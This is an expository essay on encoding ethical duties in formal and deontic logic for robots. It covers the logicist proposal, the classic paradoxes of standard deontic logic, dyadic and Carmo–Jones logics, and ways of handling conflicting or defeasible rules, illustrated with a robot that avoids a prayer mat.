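# Encoding Duty, Fear and Reverence in Formal Logic for Machines

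## What encoding ethics in logic means

Machine ethics tries to give artificial agents, both robots and programs without a body, the ability to make or follow moral judgements. It differs from the ethics of using machines. Anderson and Anderson illustrate the difference in *Machine Ethics* with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, while a robot vacuum moves by itself, so any safeguard has to be built in beforehand. This is easy for a cash dispenser, because its designers can foresee nearly everything it will do, but the designers of an eldercare robot can't, so they have to supply something more general than a list of precautions.

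One way to give a machine ethics is to write a set of principles in formal logic. To encode a norm, or formalise it, is to restate it in a language with exact rules of inference, so that a program can derive what follows from it. The idea goes back at least to Leibniz, who hoped that two philosophers in a dispute would one day sit down with their abacuses and calculate who was right.

### The logicist proposal

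Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005) at the machine ethics symposium of AAAI, the American association of AI researchers. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) generalized the approach in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. Their rule is that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen.

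People first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favor any particular one. It may be utilitarian, Kantian, based on divine commands, or a blend, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. Someone then rewrites the code as formulas and adds general truths about time, events and actions, along with local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot's program contains all of this and the logic's rules of inference. It must find a proof that each meaningful action is permissible. If it reaches no verdict, it stops and humans take over.

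### The vocabulary, on one small example

In an invented example, a cleaning robot works in a house where someone prays on a small mat, and the household wants the robot to keep its wheels off the mat. Here *m* stands for "the thing ahead is a prayer mat" and *s* stands for "the robot drives onto the thing ahead".

A **formula** is a string of such symbols that obeys a fixed grammar. For example, ¬s means "not s", and m → ¬s means "if m, then not s". A **modal operator** is a symbol placed in front of a formula to mark it as necessary, possible or, in deontic logic, obligatory. If O means "it ought to be that", then O¬s means that the robot ought not to drive onto the thing ahead. Permission can be defined using O. Something is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory, so Ps abbreviates ¬O¬s.

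An **axiom** is a formula that one takes as given. Two will do here, a norm and a fact:

1. m → O¬s
2. m

A **proof** is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. The rule *modus ponens* allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". It gives line 3, O¬s, which is the robot's prohibition. The robot still needs a proof that it may go round. Standard deontic logic, the simplest system, has an axiom that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. Applied to line 3, this axiom gives P¬s, which means that keeping off is permissible. A **theorem prover** is a program that searches for proofs or checks them.

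Logicians usually explain the meaning of a formula such as O¬s in terms of **possible worlds**. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every formula is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard account, in which the worlds acceptable from the standpoint of a given world are those where everything obligatory in the given world holds. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds and permissible if it is true in at least one.

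The two axioms do not prove ¬s, the claim that the robot in fact stays off the mat. We can show this with a **countermodel**, a situation in which the axioms are true and the claimed conclusion is false. Two worlds are enough: the actual one, where the robot is sitting on the mat, and a single acceptable one, where the robot went round it. Both axioms hold in the actual world, but ¬s is false there. Because agents can break obligations, proving that a machine has a duty does not by itself prove that it will comply.

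A second countermodel matters more in practice. If a doormat replaces the prayer mat, the fact becomes ¬m, but the robot cannot prove that it may drive on. The axioms don't exclude the possibility that the doormat is wet and that the robot stays off it for that reason in every acceptable world. Under the logicist rule, the robot therefore halts at the front door. Such a robot could prove very little about what it may do from a code that consists only of prohibitions, so somebody has to write in the permissions too.

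### What a proof buys

Bringsjord and colleagues work through a case in which two robots run an intensive care unit at night. One looks after a patient on life support, the other a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. The first robot could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could withhold the drug to save money. Standard deontic logic doesn't represent who does what, so they use a richer operator, "this agent ought to see to it that".

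They then compare four candidate codes. A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to end the life support, and a longer version also obliges the second to withhold the drug. A milder code obliges the second robot not to withhold the drug, and its longer version adds that the first must not touch the life support. They use the prover to check whether the best outcome, proper care for both patients, follows from each code. It follows only from the longer version of the mild code. The short version contains nothing wicked, but it gives the first robot no duty, so there is a countermodel in which that robot ends the life support.

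The proof also needs an added assumption that the robots carry out their stringent obligations. Without it, the prover could prove what the robots ought to do but not what would happen, as with the mat. The guarantee therefore holds only if someone has built robots that do what their proofs require.

Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot that passes a thousand trials can still fail the next one, whereas a conclusion that follows from true premises cannot be false. They are right, but all the risk then lies in whether the premises are true. They acknowledge three weaknesses: people will break their obligations and leave robots in situations that are already wrong, where standard deontic logic can run into contradiction; proof search is slow; and the method cannot be used where humans cannot state a code.

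### Solid-state logic, and where the difficulty lies

Solid-state logic is logic carried out by transistor circuits, such as those in any ordinary computer chip. A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Four transistors make a gate whose output is off only when both inputs are on, and enough copies of that gate can compute any true-or-false function of finitely many inputs. Gates that feed back into each other store bits. Together with a memory and a stored program, these circuits make a general-purpose computer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can imitate any other if it receives a description of the other as input. A real chip falls short of Turing's machine only in having finite memory and time.

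The logic of obligation differs from the logic of a chip's gates. A gate's output depends only on whether its inputs are true or false, but whether the robot is on the mat does not settle whether it ought to be. The gates do not need to compute "ought", because the chip stores O¬s ("it ought not to be the case that s") as a string of symbols and the prover transforms the string by rule. Bringsjord and colleagues take this approach by programming the rules of proof and leaving out the possible worlds, which turns the deontic operators into ordinary function symbols that a standard prover can handle.

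Silicon therefore adds no limit on what a logic can express, but time and memory still limit what a machine can compute. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that an ethical code, its background truths and its local facts would come to no more than about four million formulas, which they thought manageable even in 2006. Some logics have no procedure that always finishes with an answer, but that limit applies to computation in any material. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a procedure that always finishes for logics in the "see to it that" family.

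The hard part is the specification, the statement of what the machine ought to do. Ethicists who work on machines, Anderson and Anderson warn, must accept that a program tolerates no vagueness. Consider Isaac Asimov's First Law, from his robot stories: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for it, with Oₓ for "x ought to see to it that":

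∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Oₓ¬p))

The formula means that for every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure that human, the robot ought to see to it that the state of affairs does not obtain. Taken literally, this gives each robot a duty to prevent every injury to every human. The philosopher James Moor noticed the same problem in the English version, remarking in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that the law might oblige our robot servants to roam the world preventing harm. The formula also leaves "Injurious" undefined, and faster hardware would help with neither problem.

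"Prayer mat" is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a mat counts as one while it lies rolled up in a shop, or whether a towel does when a traveller prays on it. Worshippers stand on the mat, so a rule that nobody may step on it would be wrong, and the rule has to be about robots, shoes or dirt instead. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) repeats a similar verdict about programs that monitor an agent while it runs, which is that the biggest bottleneck is writing down what to monitor. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2006 that one cannot simply give a robot Asimov's laws in English. Language models now make this possible, but their output is not a proof.

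### Conformity, derivation, attitude

Suppose three robots have cleaned the house for a year, leaving identical tracks on the floor and never touching the mat. Whether each has succeeded depends on what the household asked for.

A robot whose builder drew a no-go rectangle on its map meets the standard of **conformity**, which requires only that its conduct match the norm, for whatever reason. Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. His examples are cash dispensers that pay out the right amount and aircraft alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

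Another robot has the two axioms and a camera, and works out each time that it should go round the mat. This is called **derivation**, because the machine reaches its verdicts from stated principles. It is roughly what Moor means by an explicit ethical agent, and what the logicist proposal aims at. If the mat is moved a metre to the left, the robot with the rectangle drives over it, but the robot with the axioms does not, provided that its camera still reports *m*. The distinction can be less clear, for instance if the rectangle moves with a tag sewn into the mat. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

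The last robot, if such a robot is possible, keeps off the mat because it reveres what the mat is for. It meets the standard of **attitude**, which requires a machine to act from the attitude that the norm calls for. Meeting this standard probably takes something like Moor's full ethical agent, which has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will.

Moor describes explicit agents as acting "from" ethics and not merely according to it. Kant asks for more. *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that acting from duty means being moved by respect for the moral law, and that this respect is partly a feeling. In Kant's view, conduct that fits duty for some other reason has no moral worth, however useful it is. Moor answers worries about consciousness by pointing out that a chess program has none and plays chess well. The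 disagreement is over whether ethics resembles chess, where playing well consists only of making good moves. The comparison seems fair for a rule about keeping wheels off a mat. It is much less convincing for a norm that requires reverence, because the right action only partly satisfies such a norm.

The usual tests differ in how much they show about a machine's reasoning. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which measures conformity: a machine passes if enough of its choices match those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. Moor would rather judge the machine's justifications, since people disagree about the answers. This comes closer to testing derivation, but a machine could give a good justification that played no part in producing the act. In principle, the logicist design prevents this, because the robot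 may not act until it has the proof.

### Duty, fear and reverence

A working definition of a duty is a requirement on an agent to do or not do something in certain circumstances, whether or not it wants to. The operator O captures the requirement but not what the agent wants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Kant, the ordinary idea of duty joins a rule to a felt constraint. Kant held that a holy will, with no contrary desires to overcome, would do right without being under a duty. Moor asks why robots could not be built more like angels than we are. In Kant's terms, such robots would have a law but arguably no duties, though an engineer can write O for a robot with or without contrary desires.

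Fear is an agent's appraisal (its evaluation of an event, action or object) that something threatens what it values, together with a readiness to avoid the threat. Reverence is an attitude of awe, respect and restraint towards something the agent holds to be greater than itself. The two are similar, and Kant's respect for the moral law is a feeling akin to both awe and fear. But a robot that stays off the mat for fear that its owner would scrap it loses that reason if the owner stops caring, while a reverent robot would stay off regardless. The formula O¬s can't express either attitude, because it doesn't represent what the attitude is towards or how the agent appraises it.

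### Principles by hand, judgements from examples

In the mat example, a person wrote the norm. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, call this approach top-down: designers implement a particular ethical theory so that the agent follows it. In a bottom-up approach, the agent's ethical model emerges from experience or examples, without anyone stating the theory. For example, people could label thousands of pictures of robots in homes "fine" or "disrespectful" and train a program to predict the labels. A robot using the program might then keep off altar cloths, even if no rule-writer had thought of them. The best-known large-scale attempt is Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgement, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

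*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) summarises the usual objection to each approach: fixed rules are too rigid for situations their authors did not foresee, and learned judgements lack a transparent justification. According to the paper, both problems persist in systems that use language models.

How a machine acquires a principle is a separate question from how it uses it, so bottom-up methods do not always go with conformity, or top-down methods with derivation. Dyoub and colleagues favour inductive logic programming, which learns explicit logical rules from a fairly small number of examples. People can read and correct these rules, and a program can reason from them as it would from any others. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines the approaches differently. Its agent learns how to act by trial and reward, while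 a separate unit reasons about the norms that apply.

Even the mat robot is a hybrid. A person wrote m → O¬s, but the camera software that determines whether *m* is true almost certainly learned from pictures. If the software mistakes the prayer mat for a bath mat, the prover never receives *m* and so never derives the prohibition, even though it has made no logical error.

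## Writing a duty as a formula

People in the house with the prayer mat would tell a robot "stay off the mat", not "it is obligatory that you stay off the mat". The first is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. This is a problem for any logic of duty, because a conclusion follows from premises when it can't be false while they are true. If commands have no truth value, it seems that nothing can follow from them. Yet people reason with commands every day. From "stay off every prayer mat" and "this is a prayer mat", anyone would conclude "stay off this one". Philosophers call this conflict Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen.

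The usual reply separates a norm from a statement about a norm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official who says "You may park here for one hour" grants a permission, while a passer-by who says it reports an existing permission, and that report is true or false. Deontic logic can then cover only reports. In the robot's axiom m → O¬s, O¬s reports what the household's rules require, and it is true because someone in the household gave the order.

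That still leaves open when a set of norms requires something. If the household ordered one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, has it ordered both together? Standard deontic logic works with reports of what norms require, whereas input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, works on the norms themselves. It treats each norm as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b", takes in the facts and puts out the obligations that the pairs generate, so no norm needs a truth value. But because an obligation is an output, it is unclear how to place one inside a longer sentence such as "the nurse believes that murder is wrong".

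### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". It keeps all the tautologies (formulas such as "A or not A" that are true whatever their parts mean) and the rule modus ponens. It adds two axioms and a rule:

- **Distribution:** O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A brings B with it, and A ought to be, then B ought to be.
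- **No conflict:** OA → ¬O¬A, the axiom behind the robot's permission to keep off the mat.
- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem, so is OA.

The semantics uses the acceptable worlds described earlier and adds the condition that every world has at least one world acceptable from it. The distribution axiom holds because if A → B and A are both true in all the acceptable worlds, so is B. The no-conflict axiom holds because there is at least one acceptable world, so A and ¬A can't both be true in all of them. A theorem is true in every world and therefore in the acceptable ones.

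Necessitation looks odd because it obliges the robot to be on the mat or off it, and it rules out a universe in which nothing is obligatory. Logicians mostly accept this as a convenience. But combined with distribution, necessitation yields a stronger rule, often called inheritance, under which whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A → B), and distribution turns this into OA → OB.

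### Ross's letter

Alf Ross published the best-known objection to inheritance in 1941. Let *l* stand for "the letter is posted" and *b* for "the letter is burned".

1. Ol (premise)
2. l → (l ∨ b) (tautology; ∨ means "or")
3. O(l → (l ∨ b)) (necessitation, from 2)
4. Ol → O(l ∨ b) (distribution, from 3)
5. O(l ∨ b) (modus ponens, from 1 and 4)

We have derived a duty to post the letter or burn it from a duty to post it, and someone can fulfil the derived duty by burning the letter.

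Some philosophers answer that the paradox is an error of translation. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attribute it to an elementary confusion, and Héctor-Neri Castañeda to the habits of conversation. Nobody who knows that John ought to post a letter would tell him to post it or burn it, because in English that suggests he may choose. But the formula in line 5 does not make burning the letter permissible, and line 1 still holds, so anyone who burns it has broken a duty.

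The answer is right about the formula, but it only helps if the machine considers its duties together. A planner that picks one obligation from its list and fulfils it in the easiest way might well burn the letter, so its programmers have to make it test each plan against every obligation. Other logicians, including Lou Goble and Frank Jackson, reject inheritance. That blocks line 5, but unless another rule replaces it, a robot with a duty to wash and dry the cups can no longer derive that it ought to wash them.

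### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox (1984) starts from a duty that applies only to a wrongdoer. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Let *k* stand for "Smith murders Jones" and *q* for "Smith is gentle about it".

1. O¬k (premise)
2. k → O(k ∧ q) (premise)
3. k (premise)
4. O(k ∧ q) (modus ponens, from 2 and 3)
5. (k ∧ q) → k (tautology)
6. O(k ∧ q) → Ok (inheritance, from 5)
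7. Ok (modus ponens, from 4 and 6)
8. ¬O¬k (no conflict, from 7)

Line 7 means that Smith ought to murder Jones, and line 8 contradicts line 1.

One can blame the translation here too. An older puzzle by Arthur Prior has the same form. Jones ought to help a man whom thieves have robbed, so by inheritance the robbery ought to have happened. But the robbery is a fact, *r*, and only the help, *h*, is obligatory, so the correct formula is r ∧ Oh, not O(r ∧ h).

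The same fix works less well for Smith. If the duty concerns only the manner of the act, line 2 becomes k → O(k → q), "if he murders Jones, it ought to be that any such murder is gentle". This removes the contradiction, but only because the new formula adds nothing to O¬k. Smith murders nobody in the acceptable worlds, so O¬k already implies O(k → q). It also implies O(k → ¬q), "it ought to be that any such murder is brutal".

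### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm had shown in 1963 that the trouble is general. He considered four sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

The sentence about what Jones ought to do if he doesn't go is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once someone has broken another obligation. Apologies, fines and repairs all involve such obligations. In English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A translation ought to preserve both properties. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most literal one runs:

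1. Og (premise)
2. O(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → O¬t (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. Og → Ot (distribution, from 2)
6. Ot (modus ponens, from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (no conflict, from 6)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Dropping the no-conflict axiom doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that under the remaining rules, a single pair like Ot and O¬t still implies that everything is obligatory. Those rules also yield O(g ∧ ¬t), a duty to go and not tell, which nobody would infer from Chisholm's sentences.

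The other option is to move the O in one or both of the conditional sentences. That leaves four combinations.

| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" | What goes wrong | Derived duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The set is inconsistent | To tell and not to tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og | To tell |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot follows from ¬g | Not to tell |
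| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both conditionals are redundant | None |

O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og by inheritance, because Jones goes in every acceptable world. Og yields "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns their house down" in the same way. g → Ot follows from ¬g because a conditional in this logic is true whenever its first part is false. The last column matters most for a machine. With O(g → t) and O(¬g → ¬t), a robot in Jones's position would announce a visit it isn't going to make.

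Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, faced the same choice when they gave conditional norms to a theorem prover. They chose A → OB because O(A → B) leads easily to inconsistent codes. Their example was a psychological test in which people see one side of a card and decide whether to turn it over, given the rule that a card with a vowel on one side ought to have an even number on the other. A card showing a 7 needs checking, since there may be a vowel behind it, but the prover could derive nothing about what its letter side ought to show. An ordinary conditional from vowel to even number also implies that a card without an even number has no vowel. A → OB does not imply the corresponding norm, that a card without an even number ought not to have a vowel, so they added it by hand.

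All four of these translations of Chisholm's paradox fail, so the problem is not just a poor choice among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is almost universal agreement that no combination of SDL's O and its "if" can express a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Ranking the worlds

SDL divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once Jones has stayed at home, every world still open to him is unacceptable, and the logic does not distinguish bad worlds from worse ones. The standard repair adds a ranking of worlds from better to worse and a new operator, dyadic obligation, written O(A|B) and read "given B, A is obligatory". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 account, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best worlds in which B holds. An unconditional duty OA becomes O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so the condition excludes no worlds.

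For Jones, four worlds are enough.

| World | Jones goes | Jones tells them | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | best |
| w2 | no | no | second |
| w3 | yes | no | worst |
| w4 | no | yes | worst |

All three obligations hold together in this ranking, once we write Jones's basic duty as an obligation with the empty condition ⊤:

- O(g|⊤) is true, because the best of all the worlds is w1, and he goes there.
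- O(t|g) is true, because he goes in w1 and w3, and in the better of these, w1, he tells them.
- O(¬t|¬g) is true, because he stays at home in w2 and w4, and in the better of these, w2, he doesn't tell them.

If w2 is the actual world, ¬g is also true, so the set is consistent. The set is also independent, because each formula can fail while the others hold. Only O(g|⊤) fails if w2 is raised to the level of w1, only O(t|g) fails if w3 is raised to the level of w1, and only O(¬t|¬g) fails if w4 is raised to the level of w2. Only ¬g fails if w1 is the actual world.

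This approach also handles Smith's case. We rank worlds without the murder highest, worlds with a gentle murder next, and worlds with a brutal murder lowest. Then O(¬k|⊤) and O(k ∧ q|k) are both true, and O(k|⊤), the claim that Smith ought to murder Jones, is false.

Lennart Åqvist turned this idea into a proof system called **E**. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) sets it out in full. Distribution and inheritance both hold in **E** as long as the condition stays the same. Ross's paradox therefore remains, because if Jones posts the letter in all the best worlds, "posted or burned" is true in all of them. **E** also has the axiom O(A|A). Applied to Smith, it gives O(k|k), "given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him". This is trivial as a claim about the ranking, since the best murder-worlds are murder-worlds,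 but it would be appalling as advice. It therefore matters a great deal when a machine may turn a conditional duty into an instruction.

### When a duty comes loose from its condition

Factual detachment derives a plain OA from O(A|B) when B is true, and deontic detachment does so when B is obligatory. If we accept both rules, Chisholm's contradiction returns, because factual detachment gives O¬t from Jones's staying at home and deontic detachment gives Ot from his duty to go. Hansson's ranking supports only deontic detachment, because even if Jones stays at home, the best of all the worlds is still w1, where he tells his neighbours.

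Logicians disagree about which rule to keep. Defenders of factual detachment say that the duty to tell belongs to ideal circumstances and doesn't guide a man who isn't going. Gentle murder is awkward for them because the fact that Smith will murder Jones would give him a duty to do so gently, even though he could still refrain altogether. Defenders of deontic detachment have to explain what use a conditional duty has if the truth of its condition is never enough to produce an unconditional duty.

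As a compromise, many logicians infer OA from O(A|B) and the premise that B is *settled*, meaning that nobody can change it any more. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you are going to break the promise. On Monday you still ought to keep it and have nothing to apologise for. Once Friday has passed and you haven't helped, you ought to apologise. This seems to be what a careful person would say, and the compromise seems the right rule for a machine too.

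This notation requires more work from the programmer. The mat rule becomes O(¬s|m), which means that, given a prayer mat ahead, the robot ought to keep off it. A backup duty might be O(v|m ∧ s), where *v* stands for "the robot reverses straight off", to cover the case where the robot has driven onto the mat. The robot can't change what kind of mat lies in front of it, so the duty to keep off detaches as soon as the camera detects *m*. But the robot can control whether it drives onto the mat until its wheels touch it. If the program treats a prediction of *s* as settled, the robot will prepare to reverse when it ought to steer away. The programmer therefore has to mark which conditions the robot controls, and the program has to update the marks as time passes.

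Once it is settled that Jones will stay at home, w1 and w3 drop out of the ranking and w2 becomes the best remaining world, so the duty not to tell correctly follows. But "Jones ought to go" is false in the reduced ranking, so no formula records that he broke a duty. A machine that is supposed to report its violations needs that record.

The other drawback is that duties don't carry over to more specific conditions. A prover can't derive from O(g|⊤) that Jones ought to go given that it rains. The logic has to block this step in general, because the same step would yield O(g|¬g), a duty to go given that he doesn't go. So for each circumstance that isn't settled, someone has to add a premise that it makes no difference to the duty.

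### Carmo and Jones's logic

Between 1997 and 2022, José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a series of systems to address these problems. They replace the ranking with a function that assigns to each context (a set of worlds still open) the propositions obligatory in it. O(A|B) now means that A is obligatory in any context where B is fixed and A is still possible. The duty to go therefore also applies when it rains, without an extra axiom.

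They also call something *actually* fixed if it is unalterable given, among other things, what people have decided to do, and *necessarily* fixed if it would be unalterable whatever they decided. Each notion has its own detachment rule. If O(A|B) holds, B is actually fixed, and A and ¬A are both still actually possible, then A is an actual obligation, OₐA. The rule for ideal obligations, OᵢA, is the same with "necessarily" in place of "actually". Because both rules require ¬A to be possible, O(k|k) yields no duty to commit the murder once the murder is fixed.

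Suppose that Jones has decided not to go, though he could have decided otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia works through a broken promise of the same form, and its derivation also applies here. Ideally Jones ought to go and tell, Oᵢ(g ∧ t), and actually he ought not to tell, Oₐ¬t. These duties don't contradict each other because their operators differ, and the formulas still include the ideal duty that Jones broke.

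The Encyclopedia's main objection is that it is unclear which obligation should guide Jones, who can't obey both. If the actual obligation should guide him, he has escaped his duty to go merely by deciding not to, even though he could still change his mind. In a machine this would be a dangerous loophole, because a planner that committed itself early to neglecting a duty would then have only the duties of an agent that had already neglected it. Designers could close the loophole by counting as fixed only what the machine can no longer change, but that is roughly the same as the compromise rule.

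*A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) showed that these conditions make unrelated acts obligatory after a violation. For example, if a man ought to go somewhere but doesn't, the conditions make it obligatory for him to paint his fence, even though that has nothing to do with going.

1. Going is obligatory overall.
2. A duty persists in any narrower context where it is still possible. So going is obligatory in the context "Jones goes or doesn't paint".
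3. A duty within a context gives a wider duty: either be outside the context or comply. Being outside this one means staying at home and painting. So "Jones goes or paints" is obligatory overall.
4. By persistence again, "Jones goes or paints" is obligatory in the context where he doesn't go.
5. In that context, "goes or paints" amounts to "paints". So if Jones doesn't go, he ought to paint his fence.

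The same argument with "doesn't paint" shows that he ought to leave the fence alone.

Carmo and Jones revised the logic in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) derives a milder absurdity from the revised version and checks the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean. The example is an exam graded from A down to F. Given an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A, and given a C or a D, it ought to be a C. In both cases the grade ought to be "A or C", so "A or C" is also obligatory given any grade from A to D. If an A is impossible, "A or C" can still be satisfied, but only by a C, so the obligation persists. The logic therefore implies that, given a B, C or D, the student ought to get a C, although a B is better.

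He also classified every finite model of the strongest 1997 version. In each, either there are no obligations, there is nothing to avoid, or there is one forbidden world and the only duty is to avoid it. Jones's duty to go rules out two worlds, w2 and w4, so that version can't represent even Chisholm's opening sentence.

In the earlier paper, Kjos-Hanssen traced the conflict to two readings of "obligatory". On the loose reading, anything true in all the ideal worlds of a context is obligatory there, which fits the widening in step 3. On the strict reading, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true in all the ideal worlds and no others, which fits persistence. The strict reading would avoid Ross's paradox, because "posted or burned" is also true in worlds that are not ideal. But for the same reason, "the cups are washed" would not be obligatory when the duty is to wash and dry them.

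On either reading, he proposed that a standard should relax only when no world that meets it is still open. Hansson's ranking already does this. If an A is no longer possible, the best grade left is a B, and the obligation to get "A or C" lapses. For a small household code, a ranking with settled conditions and a separate log of violations looks safer than Carmo and Jones's logic, even though it does less. It still can't represent a household that has given the robot two contradictory orders, because a ranking with a best world can't make both an act and its negation obligatory.

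## Handling conflicting duties, exceptions and side effects

Suppose one member of the household orders the robot to vacuum the hall at noon and another orders it not to. Let *p* stand for "the robot vacuums the hall at noon". If both people have the authority to give orders, the robot has two duties, Op and O¬p. In standard deontic logic, Op implies ¬O¬p by the no-conflict axiom, which contradicts the second duty. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every formula, so the prover could prove, for example, that the robot ought to drive over the prayer mat.

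People do end up with conflicting duties, so dropping the no-conflict axiom seems reasonable. Under the remaining rules, though, any such conflict still makes everything obligatory, as with Chisholm's sentences. In the proof, *q* can be any sentence, such as "the robot breaks a window".

1. Op (premise)
2. O¬p (premise)
3. p → (¬p → q) (tautology)
4. O(p → (¬p → q)) (necessitation, from 3)
5. Op → O(¬p → q) (distribution, from 4)
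6. O(¬p → q) (modus ponens, from 1 and 5)
7. O¬p → Oq (distribution, from 6)
8. Oq (modus ponens, from 2 and 7)

Logicians call this deontic explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* traces it to the loss of the distinction between having two conflicting duties and having a duty to make a contradiction true. Distribution and inheritance together make the two equivalent. Yet someone who has promised to be in two places at once seems to have two duties that he can't both fulfil, rather than a duty to do the impossible.

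One way to restore the distinction is to give up aggregation, the rule that OA and OB together yield O(A ∧ B). This also means giving up the distribution axiom, which together with necessitation implies aggregation, but inheritance can stay. The robot then has both Op and O¬p but never reaches O(p ∧ ¬p), from which inheritance would produce Oq. But robots need aggregation for ordinary reasoning. If a robot ought to vacuum or mop, and ought not to vacuum, it should conclude that it ought to mop, which requires combining the two duties. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, therefore block the rule only where obligations conflict. For a consistent set of duties, their logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic.

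A household robot needs at least this much protection, because otherwise one careless order would corrupt its whole code. But at noon it still has an order to vacuum and an order not to, and the logic doesn't determine which one it should follow.

### Ranking rules or outcomes

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between duties is to rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a logic by Mark Brown that orders obligations by how stringent they are. Asimov's three laws are also a ranking. A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two laws. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how Asimov himself showed the problem with this ranking. In his story *The Bicentennial Man*, bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he can't defend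 himself without harming them, which the First Law forbids.

The ranking fails here because it ignores how much is at stake, so even a frivolous order outranks the robot's existence. This strictness may suit a few duties, perhaps including those towards sacred things, but most duties can be overridden when fulfilling them would do enough harm. A ranking also doesn't help when a duty conflicts with itself, as when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

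A designer can rank outcomes instead of rules. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, builds on a logic by John Horty that does this. Suppose a robot can choose between two acts, each with two possible outcomes. The first act's outcomes are worth 0 and 2, and the second's are worth 0 and −1. The first act is better, because none of its outcomes is worse than any outcome of the second and at least one is strictly better. An act is optimal if no other act is better, and the robot ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal act guarantees *p*. Contradictory duties can't arise, since no act guarantees both *p* and ¬*p*.

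However, if we lower the first act's worse outcome from 0 to −1, neither act is better than the other. Both are optimal, so the robot's only duties are to bring about what both acts would guarantee. If one act is vacuuming and the other is not vacuuming, they could guarantee almost nothing in common.

### Rules with exceptions

People usually resolve conflicts between rules by treating one as an exception to the other. For example, "Keep off the prayer mat" doesn't apply if someone has collapsed on the far side of it. A defeasible rule applies by default unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. Dyoub and colleagues report that ethical rules are commonly understood to be defeasible, which makes them awkward to write in classical logic, where a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

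Answer set programming is a form of logic programming designed for such rules. A rule has the form "H ← A, not B", meaning that H holds if A is true and the program can safely assume that B is false. Two rules would do for the mat:

- forbidden(X) ← prayer_mat(X), not emergency(X)
- permitted(X) ← thing(X), not forbidden(X)

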